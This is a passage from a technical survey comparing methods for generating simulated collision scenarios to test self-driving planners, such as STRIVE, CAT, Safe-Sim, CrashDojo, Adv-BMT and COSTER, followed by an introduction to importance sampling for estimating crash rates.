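The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss is a negative log-probability, the formula amounts to a bell curve over the weights with covariance $H^{-1}$, which is narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide in directions where it is flat. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A step of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.05 in the first direction and by 0.000005 in the second, so the search should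 move in the second.

For a model with 27 million weights, $H$ would have more than 700 trillion entries. Dyro and colleagues use a randomised method that finds only the few most sharply curved directions, and store these as the columns of a matrix $P$. A tenth of the training data was enough to recover over 80% of them. They then strip these directions out of any proposed change:

$$\Delta\tilde\theta=(I-PP^{T})\,\Delta\theta$$

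The search minimises the distance between the adversary and a target vehicle at their closest approach:

$$\min_\theta\ \operatorname{softmin}_t\lVert x_t^{\text{adv}}(\theta)-x_t^{\text{target}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert\le r,\quad PP^{T}(\theta-\theta^*)=0$$

The softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. After each step, the program removes the sensitive part of the change and shrinks the rest if it is longer than $r$. The target follows its recorded path, so the search doesn't tailor the crash to any particular planner.

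The claim that the collisions are realistic depends on the radius $r$, which was adjusted by eye on ten scenes until each contained a mild collision. This weakens the claim, because a radius chosen to produce collisions can't be independent evidence that they are realistic. Dyro and colleagues suggest a statistical method for calibrating $r$ in future.

The training loss is a lenient standard anyway, because it averages over all the data. A change in the weights can leave the loss almost unchanged and still make the van drive absurdly in one unusual scene. Crashes contribute so little to the loss that it also barely rises when a predictor's behaviour near a crash gets worse.

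With MTR and Waymo scenes, the method produced 505 collisions. To make a compact test suite, Dyro and colleagues sorted them into eight clusters by features such as the adversary's speed, the relative speed and the angle of impact. They then gave the target vehicle a simple policy that follows the recorded path and brakes hard if a collision seems near. The vehicle braked in every scene of the four fastest clusters. In two slow clusters, made up mostly of side impacts at about 2.5 m/s, it failed to brake in 59% and 55% of scenes.

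The clusters point to a specific weakness, slow threats from the side. But the count records only whether the vehicle started to brake, not whether braking prevented the crash, and the method has no escape test. The adversary came from behind in 241 of the 505 collisions. STRIVE's rules discourage such crashes because they usually result from a careless driver behind rather than a fault in the planner.

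### Reweighting a list of candidates

The cheapest search just chooses from what a predictor already offers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, use a predictor called DenseTNT to propose 32 paths for one adversary, each with a probability. (CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training and has no connection with CAT-K.) Write $X$ for the map and the first second of movement, $A$ for the adversary's future path and $B$ for the tested vehicle's. Then

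$$P(A,B\mid\text{crash},X)\propto P(A\mid X)\,P(B\mid A,X)\,P(\text{crash}\mid A,B)$$

By Bayes' rule, the left side is proportional to the probability of a crash given both paths, times the joint probability of the two paths. That joint probability is the product of the probability of the adversary's path and the probability of the tested vehicle's path in response. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary does not react to the tested vehicle, which lets them use an ordinary predictor for $P(A\mid X)$.

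A predictor trained on human driving would be a poor guide to how the tested vehicle reacts. They use its last five drives through the same scene instead. For the crash term they check whether the two boxes overlap. The score of candidate $i$ is

$$S_i=p_i\sum_j q_j\,c_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the predictor's probability for the candidate, $q_j$ is the weight of recorded drive $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is $0.99^k$ if the boxes first overlap at step $k$ and 0 if they never do. Early crashes count for more because predictions become less certain with time.

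Take the left turn, with three candidates for the van and two recorded drives of the tested vehicle, each with a weight of 0.5. In one drive it turns ahead of the van, and in the other it waits and turns five seconds into the scene. With ten steps a second:

| Van's path | Probability | Overlap with early turn | Overlap with late turn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.70 | none | none | 0 |
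| Slows down | 0.20 | none | step 50 | 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.605 = 0.061 |
| Speeds up | 0.10 | step 20 | none | 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.818 = 0.041 |

CAT chooses to have the van slow down. If the tested vehicle had recently turned early more often, so that the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, the scores would be 0.036 for slowing down and 0.057 for speeding up, and CAT would have the van speed up. The choice therefore depends on how the planner has recently driven. But the slow van is only dangerous to a car that turns at a fixed time regardless of traffic. A working planner would detect the van and wait a little longer.

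Published results show the same gap between fixed and reactive driving. Zhang and colleagues ran CAT on 100 Waymo scenes, with the tested vehicle repeating its log, following IDM, or under the control of a network trained by reinforcement learning:

| Traffic | Crashes with log replay | Crashes with IDM | Crashes with trained network | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
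| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153 |
| CAT, one earlier drive | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.66 |
| CAT, five earlier drives | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.34 |

IDM crashed in a third of the scenes with no adversary, so the search doesn't account for all of the 86%. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports an outside test in which CAT hit a replayed vehicle in 94.85% of scenes but a different trained driver in only 30.33%.

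Nie and colleagues also found that CAT's adversaries often crossed road lines, even though every path came from a predictor trained on ordinary driving. Choosing the most dangerous of 32 candidate paths favours unusual ones, some of which are bad predictions. Advocates of repairing the model first expect this. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise adversarial optimisation more generally for often producing unrealistic behaviour.

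Nie and colleagues' answer is to retrain the predictor so that its list improves. From one pretrained model they make two versions, one that leans towards danger and one that leans towards ordinary driving. In both, training ranks any path that obeys the map above any path that breaks it. A developer then mixes the two versions' weights,

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

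and raises $\lambda$ for a more aggressive adversary. At its most aggressive setting, their method hit the trained driver in 28.42% of scenes, almost as often as CAT, with about a fifth of the penalty for crossing lines.

Zhang and colleagues designed CAT mainly for training, where speed matters most. In tests on 100 unseen scenes with recorded traffic, a driver trained against CAT's adversaries crashed 13.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% for one trained on recorded traffic alone. The improvement was larger against new CAT adversaries (28.2% compared with 43.3%), but these came from the same generator as the adversaries used in training.

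### Gradients, planner access and time

| Method | What it searches | Derivatives | Use of the planner | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 32 numbers per vehicle | through the traffic model | one run at each of 200 steps | 2.5 to 7 minutes |
| Weight search (Dyro and colleagues) | the predictor's weights | through the predictor, plus its curvature | none | – |
| CAT | 32 candidate paths | none | up to five earlier drives | about 3 seconds |

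The planner determines which requirement matters most. If a company's driving software runs only in real time, STRIVE's 200 six-second runs take 20 minutes per scene, and CAT's five earlier drives take under a minute. Without the stand-in, STRIVE's kind of search would be much slower. Rempe and colleagues estimate that the direct search over accelerations would take several hours per scene, because it has to test the reactive planner's response to each small change. The weight search never runs the planner, so a developer can reuse its crashes for every new software version, but the developer needs the predictor's training data to estimate the curvature.

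CAT gains speed by fixing the van's path before the test begins, but *RCG* (2025) notes that the van then can't adapt during a rollout. If the tested vehicle stops early, the van carries on to where the collision would have been. *DeepMF* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the same calculation at intervals during the scene. It also trains a network to choose the adversary, whereas CAT uses labels in the Waymo data.

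### Motion that a search cannot reach

A search can only find motion that the model can produce, a range statisticians call the model's support. CAT has the narrowest support. If none of its 32 candidates hits the tested vehicle, every score is zero and the search has no basis for choosing among them. STRIVE's bell curves have no cutoff, but its decoder learned from ordinary driving, and Rempe and colleagues report that it has difficulty making a parked car pull out into traffic. Real drivers do this regularly, but the nuScenes recordings contain few examples.

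Cui and colleagues, whose model trained on the much larger Waymo dataset, show a parked car pulling out in front of the tested vehicle. Their search also allows a direct measurement of how much the limits matter. Their model has 3,969 movement tokens, and every half second the adversary takes whichever of the $n$ most probable ones brings it closest to the tested vehicle, subject to the avoidability rule. They varied $n$:

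| Tokens allowed | Collisions with log replay | Avoided by a learned planner | Difference from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

With ten tokens, the search misses most of the crashes it finds with twenty. Beyond twenty, it finds few more, and the adversary's speeds become much less like those in the logs. Cui and colleagues consider twenty the best compromise. The result supports the view that an ordinary model contains many usable crashes close to its most likely predictions, but the support is weaker than it seems, because a path made of fairly likely steps can be extremely unlikely as a whole. If each chosen token had a probability of 1%, the 16 tokens of an eight-second path would have a joint probability of $10^{-32}$.

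Some crashes are possible under a model but have the wrong probability. For example, if a model samples a new action every half second, it makes it far too improbable that the van driver looks away for two seconds. A search can still construct that path, because it chooses each step instead of sampling at random. But the path will be scored as almost impossible even though the lapse is fairly common, so a strong plausibility term will steer the search towards another crash that the model rates as more likely.

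## The case for steering generated traffic toward collisions

STRIVE's search is slow, and CAT's van can't adapt once the test has begun. Guidance is meant to avoid both problems. A generative model produces motion in small steps, and the developer adds a pull towards a collision during those steps. This requires no retraining, and the developer can change the formula for the pull to produce a different kind of crash. The simulator also reruns the model about every half second, so the van can adapt when the tested vehicle brakes or yields.

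### One guided step

Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Sim*, set out a version of guidance that researchers still used as a baseline in late 2026. Their diffusion model represents a vehicle's next 3.2 seconds as a list of accelerations and turning rates, and it takes 100 steps to turn random noise into such a list. At step $k$ the network receives the current noisy list $\tau_k$ and proposes a finished, noise-free one, $\hat\tau_0$. Without guidance, the sampler moves a little way towards the proposal and repeats. With guidance, it shifts the proposal first:

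$$\tilde\tau_0=\hat\tau_0-\alpha\,\Sigma_k\nabla_{\tau_k}J(\hat\tau_0)$$

The cost $J$ is low when the van and the tested vehicle are close together. Its gradient points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so subtracting the gradient moves the van towards a collision. $\Sigma_k$ is the noise variance at step $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. By the formula in their *Supplementary Material*, the next list is on average a weighted mix,

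$$\tau_{k-1}=w_0\,\tilde\tau_0+w_k\,\tau_k$$

with weights that depend only on how the developer has scheduled the noise. The sampler adds a little fresh noise and goes on to the next step.

Suppose the van is moving at 10 m/s and the model has only one number to choose, a constant acceleration $a$ for the next three seconds. Its current proposal is $a=0$, which would take the van 30 metres. At that moment the turning car will be 34 metres from where the van is now. Treating both cars as points, the gap between them will be

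$$J(a)=\left|34-\left(30+\tfrac12\cdot3^2\,a\right)\right|=|4-4.5a|$$

At $a=0$ the gradient is −4.5. If the product of the guidance strength and the noise variance is 0.1, the proposal shifts to 0.45 m/s² and the gap shrinks from 4 metres to about 2. If the current noisy value is 0.5, and the weights are 0.16 on the proposal and 0.84 on the noisy value, the next value will average 0.49, compared with 0.42 without guidance. (This example takes the gradient with respect to the proposal, while Safe-Sim takes it with respect to the noisy list, which requires differentiating through the network.) Each nudge is small, and after each one the network makes a new proposal that can pull the van back towards ordinary driving.

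The strength of the guidance determines which side wins. In the ideal case, guided sampling draws from

$$p_\lambda(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\,e^{-\lambda J(\tau)}$$

where $p$ is the model's ordinary distribution and $\lambda$ the overall strength. Say the model's accelerations for the van follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.7 m/s². Until the gap closes, the most probable guided acceleration is $0.7^2\times4.5\lambda$, or about $2.2\lambda$. Contact takes 0.9 m/s², so $\lambda$ has to be about 0.4, and the unguided model makes that acceleration 45% as likely as none at all. If the gap were 12 metres, contact would take 2.7 m/s² and a $\lambda$ of about 1.2, and the acceleration would be only 0.07% as likely as none.

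A developer who sets the strength high enough for wide gaps therefore gets more collisions, but more of them involve motion that has almost no support in the data. *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (2025), which introduced CCDiff, describes the same conflict between control and realism and finds it worse in safety-critical scenes.

### Safe-Sim in closed loop

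Safe-Sim's full cost has five terms:

$$J=\rho\,(J_{\text{coll}}+J_v+J_{\text{ttc}})+J_{\text{route}}+J_{\text{Gauss}}$$

The collision term sums the distances between the adversary and the tested vehicle over the next 3.2 seconds. (The published formula has a minus sign before this sum, which would drive the two apart under the update above, so the sign is presumably an error.) $J_v$ steers the speed difference at impact, and $J_{\text{ttc}}$ steers the time to collision. $J_{\text{route}}$ penalises straying from the lane, and $J_{\text{Gauss}}$ penalises coming too close to other traffic. The weight $\rho$ is largest for the vehicle nearest the tested vehicle, much as in STRIVE, unless the developer chooses an adversary in advance.

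All vehicles update their plans twice a second. To steer the van toward a collision, however, Safe-Sim predicts the tested vehicle's path with the same diffusion model that moves the traffic, instead of using the planner's own intended path. If the planner drives differently from the people in the recordings, the van heads for the wrong place.

When STRIVE's rule-based planner drove the tested vehicle, Safe-Sim's adversary hit the vehicle in 43.2% of nuScenes scenes, compared with 36.4% for STRIVE's search. Safe-Sim took an average of 105 seconds per scene, compared with 427 for STRIVE. Its accelerations were closer to those in the logs, and adversaries left the road at the same rate under both methods, 11.4%. On nuPlan, Safe-Sim's collision rate was 80%, although Chang and colleagues had trained the model only on nuScenes.

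They have less control over the type of crash. When they set the desired speed difference at impact to −2, 0 and 2 m/s, the averages were 0.90, 1.26 and 1.94 m/s, because the planner reacts too. To choose where the van hits, they start with a path from a hand-written rule, which finds the point where two lanes cross and picks an acceleration that brings the van there at the right moment. The sampler then adds noise to this path and the model removes it. With no added noise, the van hit the tested vehicle in 26.8% of scenes, but its peak sideways acceleration was 17.5 m/s², nearly twice gravity and far beyond what an ordinary car's tyres can hold. With a fifth of the full noising process, the peak fell to 2.3 m/s², but the collision rate also fell, to 14.6%, because nearly half the collisions had depended on motion that the model did not reproduce.

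Safe-Sim also produces many unintended collisions. In a test at intersections with five planners, four collided more often with other traffic than with the adversary. PDM-Closed, the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan contest, had a collision rate of 50.7% with other traffic and 26.9% with the adversary. Some of the collisions with other traffic may be the planner's fault, but the count does not separate these from collisions caused by the traffic model's errors. Chang and colleagues list two other failures: adversaries that hit a bystander before they reach the tested vehicle, and collisions in which the tested vehicle is not at fault.

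### Guiding the finished motion

Running a network 100 times at every replanning is slow, and Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, argue that repeated corrections during those 100 steps also build up errors. They use a form of flow matching that learns the average direction from noise to recorded motion. One run of the network then produces a complete list of accelerations and turning rates:

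$$a_{\text{base}}=\epsilon+u_\theta(\epsilon,0,1;C)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, $C$ describes the scene, and $u_\theta$ is the learned direction from the start of the process (0) to its end (1). Guidance begins only after this process ends. In each of 30 small updates, the program converts the list of accelerations and turning rates into a path, computes a score and adjusts the list to lower it. The score is 50 times the distance from each controlled vehicle to the nearest uncontrolled one, plus a penalty for any part of a vehicle that leaves the road. The network isn't used in these updates, so it can't make the motion more like ordinary driving, as it does in Safe-Sim.

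On one graphics card, RiskFlow took 49 seconds per scene. The diffusion models CTG, CCDiff and CTG++ took 1.7, 3.8 and 18 minutes with the same number of guidance updates. RiskFlow's vehicles also stayed closer to the road and to human patterns of acceleration. But the experiments give a strange answer to the question of whether guidance causes collisions. These are the results with five controlled vehicles in 100 nuScenes scenes:

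| Version | Scenes with a collision | Time off the road | Distance from human acceleration and jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no guidance | 48% | 4.25% | 10.94 |
| Diffusion, collision guidance | 33% | 4.12% | 11.40 |
| Flow, no guidance | 49% | 2.03% | 7.54 |
| Flow, collision guidance | 45% | 2.06% | 7.35 |
| Flow, road guidance | 44% | 0.89% | 7.39 |
| Flow, both (RiskFlow) | 46% | 0.89% | 7.69 |

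Without guidance, about half the scenes contain a collision, and adding collision guidance lowers that rate. The same happened when Li and colleagues controlled two, three, four or ten vehicles. They note that collision guidance raises the rate once road guidance is in place, but only by one or two scenes in 100.

The most likely reason is how RiskFlow counts collisions. A scene counts if any two vehicles touch, so accidental collisions between traffic agents count as much as deliberate ones. Guidance may remove some accidental collisions while adding few deliberate ones. RiskFlow also describes no separate planner in the tested vehicle in its experiments. It is good evidence that guided generation can be fast and can keep vehicles on the road, but not that guided generation finds a planner's weaknesses.

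### Fixing the manoeuvre in advance

A car that brakes hard in front of the tested vehicle and a car that cuts in from the next lane may both cause a collision, but they test different skills. If the guidance objective only rewards contact, the optimiser determines which of these happens. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a "request", set before the simulation starts, that specifies which vehicle causes the conflict, what manoeuvre it performs and when. Guidance then steers the simulated traffic to carry out the request.

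The manoeuvres come from a list of typical pre-crash situations that NHTSA published in 2007: a leading vehicle brakes, a vehicle changes lane, a vehicle drifts partly into the lane, two routes cross, or two lanes merge. A program lists every combination of nearby vehicle and manoeuvre that might apply, and puts each through seven checks. A cut-in, for example, needs a neighbouring lane in the same direction. Other checks require the type of crash to account for at least 0.5% of recorded crashes on that kind of road, and the manoeuvre to bring the vehicle within two metres of the tested vehicle's logged path. The program ranks the combinations by how few checks they fail, then by how few it can't decide, then by the strength of the crash evidence and the closeness of the encounter. Because it ranks combinations rather than rejecting those that fail a check, the one it selects may not have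 passed all seven. Only this choice of manoeuvre uses crash records, since the traffic model learned from ordinary driving.

In one nuScenes scene, the request is for a car to move 2.8 metres sideways, starting after 1.4 seconds and taking 3.5 seconds, while it speeds up from 2.4 to 4.4 m/s. Its sideways position should follow

$$d^*(t)=d_0+2.8\,S\!\left(\frac{t-1.4}{3.5}\right),\qquad S(u)=10u^3-15u^4+6u^5$$

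This curve starts and ends gently and reaches its midpoint at 3.15 seconds. Only then does the pull towards contact begin.

Every half second, after the simulator carries out five frames of motion, the generator runs again with the new positions and the planner's latest intended path. This lets the adversary respond if the tested vehicle brakes, whereas a path fixed in advance would miss it. The timer for the requested maneuver carries over between runs, because restarting it each time would let the adversary put off its lane change indefinitely. The pull toward a collision also grows when the encounter looks weak and eases when the two vehicles are already on course to collide. These updates keep the adversary pursuing a collision, but they also give it the tested vehicle's latest plan twice a second, which no human driver would have.

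Jing and colleagues limit how violently the adversary can drive:

- speed from 0 to 25 m/s
- acceleration from −6 to 3 m/s²
- sideways acceleration up to 4 m/s²
- jerk up to 10 m/s³

The jerk limit means that a car needs at least 0.6 seconds to go from steady driving to full braking. Each time the generator replans, it produces five candidate movements, checks the half second of each that it would carry out against the limits, and picks the best-scoring one that passes. If none passes, it picks the one that breaks the limits least, and the run still counts. The published limits are therefore targets, and some adversaries may exceed them.

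### CrashDojo against Safe-Sim

Jing and colleagues ran both methods on 100 nuScenes and 100 nuPlan scenes with five planners, two learned (Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner) and three rule-based (IDM, STRIVE's planner and PDM-Closed). In the table, the target is the vehicle each method chose as its adversary. The last column is the average share of time during which more than 1% of the target's body was off the road.

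| Scenes and planners | Method | Target hits tested vehicle | Target hits a bystander | Target off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, learned | CrashDojo | 34.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| | Safe-Sim | 34.5% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| nuPlan, rule-based | CrashDojo | 9.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| | Safe-Sim | 9.7% | 26.0% | 5.2% |
| nuScenes, learned | CrashDojo | 20.5% | 12.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe-Sim | 11.5% | 16.0% | 30.5% |
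| nuScenes, rule-based | CrashDojo | 7.3% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| | Safe-Sim | 8.0% | 14.7% | 31.1% |

CrashDojo's targets hit fewer bystanders and stay on the road more often in all four groups, but they reach the tested vehicle clearly more often in only one. The high off-road figures for nuScenes include cars that the map places off the road at the start.

Against rule-based planners, CrashDojo's targets were about twice as likely to hit a bystander as the tested vehicle. PDM-Closed was especially hard to hit. CrashDojo's target hit it in 3 of 200 runs, and Safe-Sim's in 7. But it still collided with some vehicle in 52 of its 100 nuPlan runs with CrashDojo. Across all three rule-based planners on nuPlan, 177 of 300 runs included a collision, but only 29 included one with the target.

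The other vehicles in these runs replayed their logs, so log replay probably caused many of the remaining collisions. Jing and colleagues report these collisions separately from contact with the target, which is more informative than a single collision rate. Replay may also explain some of the collisions with bystanders, since a replayed car can't move out of an adversary's way.

The comparison used one random seed, so a difference such as 22 contacts against 24 could easily be due to chance. It also covered a narrower range of crashes than the method allows. Of the 200 requests, 164 were for a change of speed in the same lane, only 14 were for cut-ins and none were for merges.

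A separate experiment measured the effect of guidance more directly, using three seeds and 100 other nuScenes scenes. When Diffusion Planner drove the tested vehicle, the chosen vehicle hit it in 9.0% of runs without guidance and 23.0% with it. When IDM drove, the rates were 4.3% and 14.7%. Guidance therefore made collisions with the intended target roughly two and a half to three and a half times as frequent. Replacing the specific manoeuvre with a general pull towards contact gave rates of 17.3% against Diffusion Planner and 14.0% against IDM, so specifying the manoeuvre helped against Diffusion Planner but made no clear difference against IDM.

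### Starting from the impact

Even a guided adversary fails to hit the tested vehicle most of the time. In *Adv-BMT*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by starting with the collision. They choose a moment in a driving log and add a new vehicle that overlaps the tested vehicle, with a random heading and a similar speed. A model then predicts the new vehicle's earlier positions in half-second steps, back to the start of the scene.

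The model is a transformer that learned from ordinary Waymo logs to predict motion in both directions. Each movement token combines one of 33 accelerations with one of 33 turning rates, and reversing time only changes the sign of the time step. For a vehicle moving straight ahead,

$$v_{\text{before}}=v-a\,\Delta t,\qquad x_{\text{before}}=x-\left(v-\tfrac12a\,\Delta t\right)\Delta t$$

If the van is moving at 8 m/s at impact and the model selects a token for braking at 2 m/s², then half a second earlier the van was moving at 9 m/s and was 4.25 metres further back.

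The van always hits the tested vehicle because the model keeps their final overlap fixed and generates only the van's earlier motion. A forward method has to find a path that reaches the tested vehicle, while the difficulty here is finding one with a believable beginning.

Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BMT with CAT and STRIVE on 500 Waymo scenes by changing the path of a vehicle already in each scene. Adv-BMT caused a collision in every case, compared with 47.0% for CAT and 53.4% for STRIVE. But its adversaries also hit bystanders in 39.1% of cases, compared with 27.1% for CAT and 35.8% for STRIVE. Predicting the other traffic again, so that it could react to the adversary, lowered Adv-BMT's rate only to 37.3%.

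A filter rejects vehicles that hardly move or that turn too sharply, but its limit on turning is loose. It allows heading to change by up to 0.8 per metre travelled. If that figure is in radians, the tightest turn allowed has a radius of 1.25 metres, whereas an ordinary car needs about five.

### When the tested vehicle does not follow the log

Contact is guaranteed only if the tested vehicle is where it was in the log. Suppose the van's path meets the turning car four seconds into the scene, and a new planner starts the turn one second later than the recorded driver. At 5 m/s, the car is still five metres, about its own length, from the meeting point when the van arrives. The van may therefore pass in front of it, in which case the planner has avoided the collision without reacting to the van.

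Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train drivers, then let them drive freely in 100 scenes with a planned collision. The drivers crashed in 25% to 31% of episodes, depending on their training. A driver trained only on ordinary Waymo scenes crashed in 30%, compared with 14% in the same scenes without the added vehicle. The added vehicle therefore accounts for roughly 16 percentage points, even though a collision was planned in every scene. It is unclear how many of the other planned collisions the drivers avoided by skill. They completed only 60% to 65% of their routes on average, so some may have stopped or left the road before the added vehicle arrived.

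For training, Liu and colleagues also built a version that plans each collision from the driver's recent runs, much as CAT does. This corrects for a driver who always turns a second late, but not for one who responds to the van during the run. Guidance with replanning is meant for that second case. The 100% for backward generation and the 34.5% for CrashDojo are not comparable, because CrashDojo's figure comes from planners that could get out of the way.

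### Choosing a more plausible impact

A random collision may place the van sideways across a lane or partly on the pavement at impact. Ordinary traffic contains no examples of the motion that leads there, so a model trained on it has to generate that motion without examples. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, attribute many of Adv-BMT's strange paths to this problem. Their method, COSTER, uses a model of ordinary traffic to choose when and where the impact happens.

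COSTER divides the lanes into small regions. For each region, a network predicts how likely it is to contain a vehicle, and what position, velocity and size that vehicle would have. COSTER then looks for the moment when the velocities around the tested vehicle are hardest to predict, as measured by the entropy

$$H_t=-\sum_i\bar p_t(i)\log\bar p_t(i)$$

where $\bar p_t(i)$ is the average predicted probability of velocity range $i$ in the regions nearby. If all vehicles nearby would have the same velocity, the entropy is zero, and if two velocities are equally likely it is 0.69. At the moment with the highest entropy, COSTER takes the nearby region most likely to contain a vehicle, draws a typical vehicle for it, and slides that vehicle towards the tested one until they touch. Another model then generates its motion backward and takes account of the surrounding traffic at every step.

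Kim and Choi also swapped the parts of the two methods, which separates the effect of the chosen impact from that of the backward model:

| Choice of impact | Backward model | Contact | Adversary off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Adv-BMT's | 100% | 62.3% |
| Random | COSTER's | 100% | 51.8% |
| From traffic model | Adv-BMT's | 100% | 19.4% |
| From traffic model | COSTER's | 100% | 10.2% |

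Changing only the impact removes more than two thirds of the off-road cases, while changing only the backward model removes about a sixth, which supports the paper's explanation well. COSTER could also build a collision in 74.1% of logs, compared with 61.2% for Adv-BMT and about 9% for CAT, which needs a suitable vehicle already nearby.

The case for using entropy to pick the moment is weaker. Picking it by entropy gave more varied impact speeds and positions than picking it at random, but that variety doesn't show that people crash at such moments. Kim and Choi acknowledge that COSTER may miss dangers in predictable traffic, such as a driver who fails to notice a queue.

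The two groups disagree about whether backward generation makes good training material. Liu and colleagues found that training on their Adv-BMT scenes cut a driver's crash rate in ordinary scenes from 14% to 11%. In Kim and Choi's test, training on Adv-BMT's scenes raised the crash rate from 17% to 20% in ordinary scenes and from 32% to 38% in dangerous recorded scenes. Training on their own COSTER scenes cut the rate in the dangerous scenes from 32% to 22%. The scenes differed between the experiments, and each group's own method came out best in its own experiment, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either.

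### The distribution shift that guidance creates

Random impacts give a backward model unfamiliar input at a single point, but forward guidance does so every time the model replans, because the van's guided motion becomes part of the next input. Stronger guidance makes that input more unfamiliar, so the motion can deteriorate even if the guidance strength stays the same. Li and colleagues describe the symptoms as jitter, abnormal acceleration and driving off the road.

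Safe-Sim shows how much of the collision rate can depend on such motion. When Chang and colleagues removed the terms that keep vehicles on their routes and apart from other traffic, the rate of contact with the tested vehicle rose from 23.9% to 53.5%, and the rate at which adversaries left the road rose from 13.8% to 23.1%. The paper's realism score, which compares accelerations and jerks with the logs, stayed at 0.58. The score averages over all the traffic, so one badly driven adversary has little effect on it.

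RiskFlow's realism score fell from 0.92 with two controlled vehicles to 0.58 with ten. Most of the decline comes from letting the model move more vehicles, since their final positions were about as far from the log without guidance (3.20 and 6.72 metres) as with it (3.14 and 6.73 metres). Collision guidance made acceleration and jerk 1% to 4% less human-like in the diffusion version and very slightly more human-like in the flow version. That fits Li and colleagues' argument for guiding only the finished motion, though the effects are small.

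CrashDojo's three-seed experiment measures this better because it scores the adversary alone. When the guidance was a general pull towards contact, the adversary's accelerations and jerks were about 7% further from those of recorded drivers than with no guidance. When the guidance specified a manoeuvre, they were 5% to 7% closer than with no guidance, although this version caused at least as many collisions. A smooth reference path evidently prevents some of the distortion and corrects some of the model's own rough driving. But after seven seconds the adversary was about 20 metres from its logged position, and the scene around it no longer resembled the one the recorded driver had faced.

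## The case for crashes at their real frequency

A search or a guided simulation might find two collisions during left turns, one with a probability of one in ten million per turn and the other one in a trillion. A fleet that makes ten million such turns a year would have the more likely crash about once a year and the other about once in 100,000 years. A developer who doesn't know these probabilities can't tell from the two recordings which crash is more urgent or whether the vehicle is safe enough to release.

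In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) object for this reason to methods that look for any crash at all. They want a test to estimate the probability of an accident in standard traffic, which also lets engineers rank crashes by likelihood. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test that concentrates on extreme traffic could miss many of these crashes.

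On this view, simulated crashes have to occur at known rates. Statisticians have good methods for estimating tiny probabilities without running billions of simulations. It is much harder to build simulated traffic in which dangerous behaviour is as common as on real roads.

### How importance sampling works

Let $x$ be everything that the traffic does in one run, including where each road user starts and every movement it makes. The traffic model gives this run the probability $P(x)$. If $A$ is a crash of the tested vehicle, its probability is

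$$P(A)=\sum_x P(A\mid x)\,P(x)$$

Plain sampling draws runs according to $P(x)$ and counts the crashes. Importance sampling draws them from another distribution, $q(x)$, in which dangerous runs are more common. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$P(A)=\sum_x P(A\mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(A\mid x_i)\,W(x_i),\qquad W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

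The weight $W$ corrects for the sampler making crashes too common. If a run is a thousand times as likely under the sampler as under the traffic model, a crash in that run counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every run that could end in a crash.

Suppose again that the tested vehicle crashes in one left turn in a million, so $p=10^{-6}$. For a standard error of 10%, plain sampling needs about 100 million runs, or 25 years of simulated driving at eight seconds each. Now suppose a sampler makes every kind of crash 10,000 times as common, so that 1% of runs end in one. Each crash then has a weight of $10^{-6}/10^{-2}=10^{-4}$. If 10,000 runs contain 100 crashes, the estimate is

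$$\frac{100\times10^{-4}}{10{,}000}=10^{-6}$$

Reaching the required standard error of about 10% takes 100 crashes, or only 22 hours of simulated driving. An even better sampler would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every run would then have a weight equal to the crash probability $p$, so a single run would give the exact answer. However, this sampler can't be built without already knowing $p$.

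The weight corrects for the sampler but not for errors in the traffic model, because $P(x)$ comes from that model. If the model's traffic makes the tested vehicle crash ten times as often as real traffic would, the estimate converges to $10^{-5}$ instead of the true $10^{-6}$, and further runs reduce only the random error.

A developer can use a simulation with the wrong absolute crash rate to compare two versions of the software if the model exaggerates every kind of crash equally. If it exaggerates some kinds more than others, the comparison can favor the wrong version. Suppose that in a million real turns, version A would crash once because a van speeds up and four times because a cyclist runs a red light, while version B would crash three times because of a van and once because of a cyclist. Version B is safer, with four crashes against five. If the model makes vans speed up ten times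 too often, the simulated totals are 14 for A and 31 for B, so A looks safer.

### Learning where the danger is

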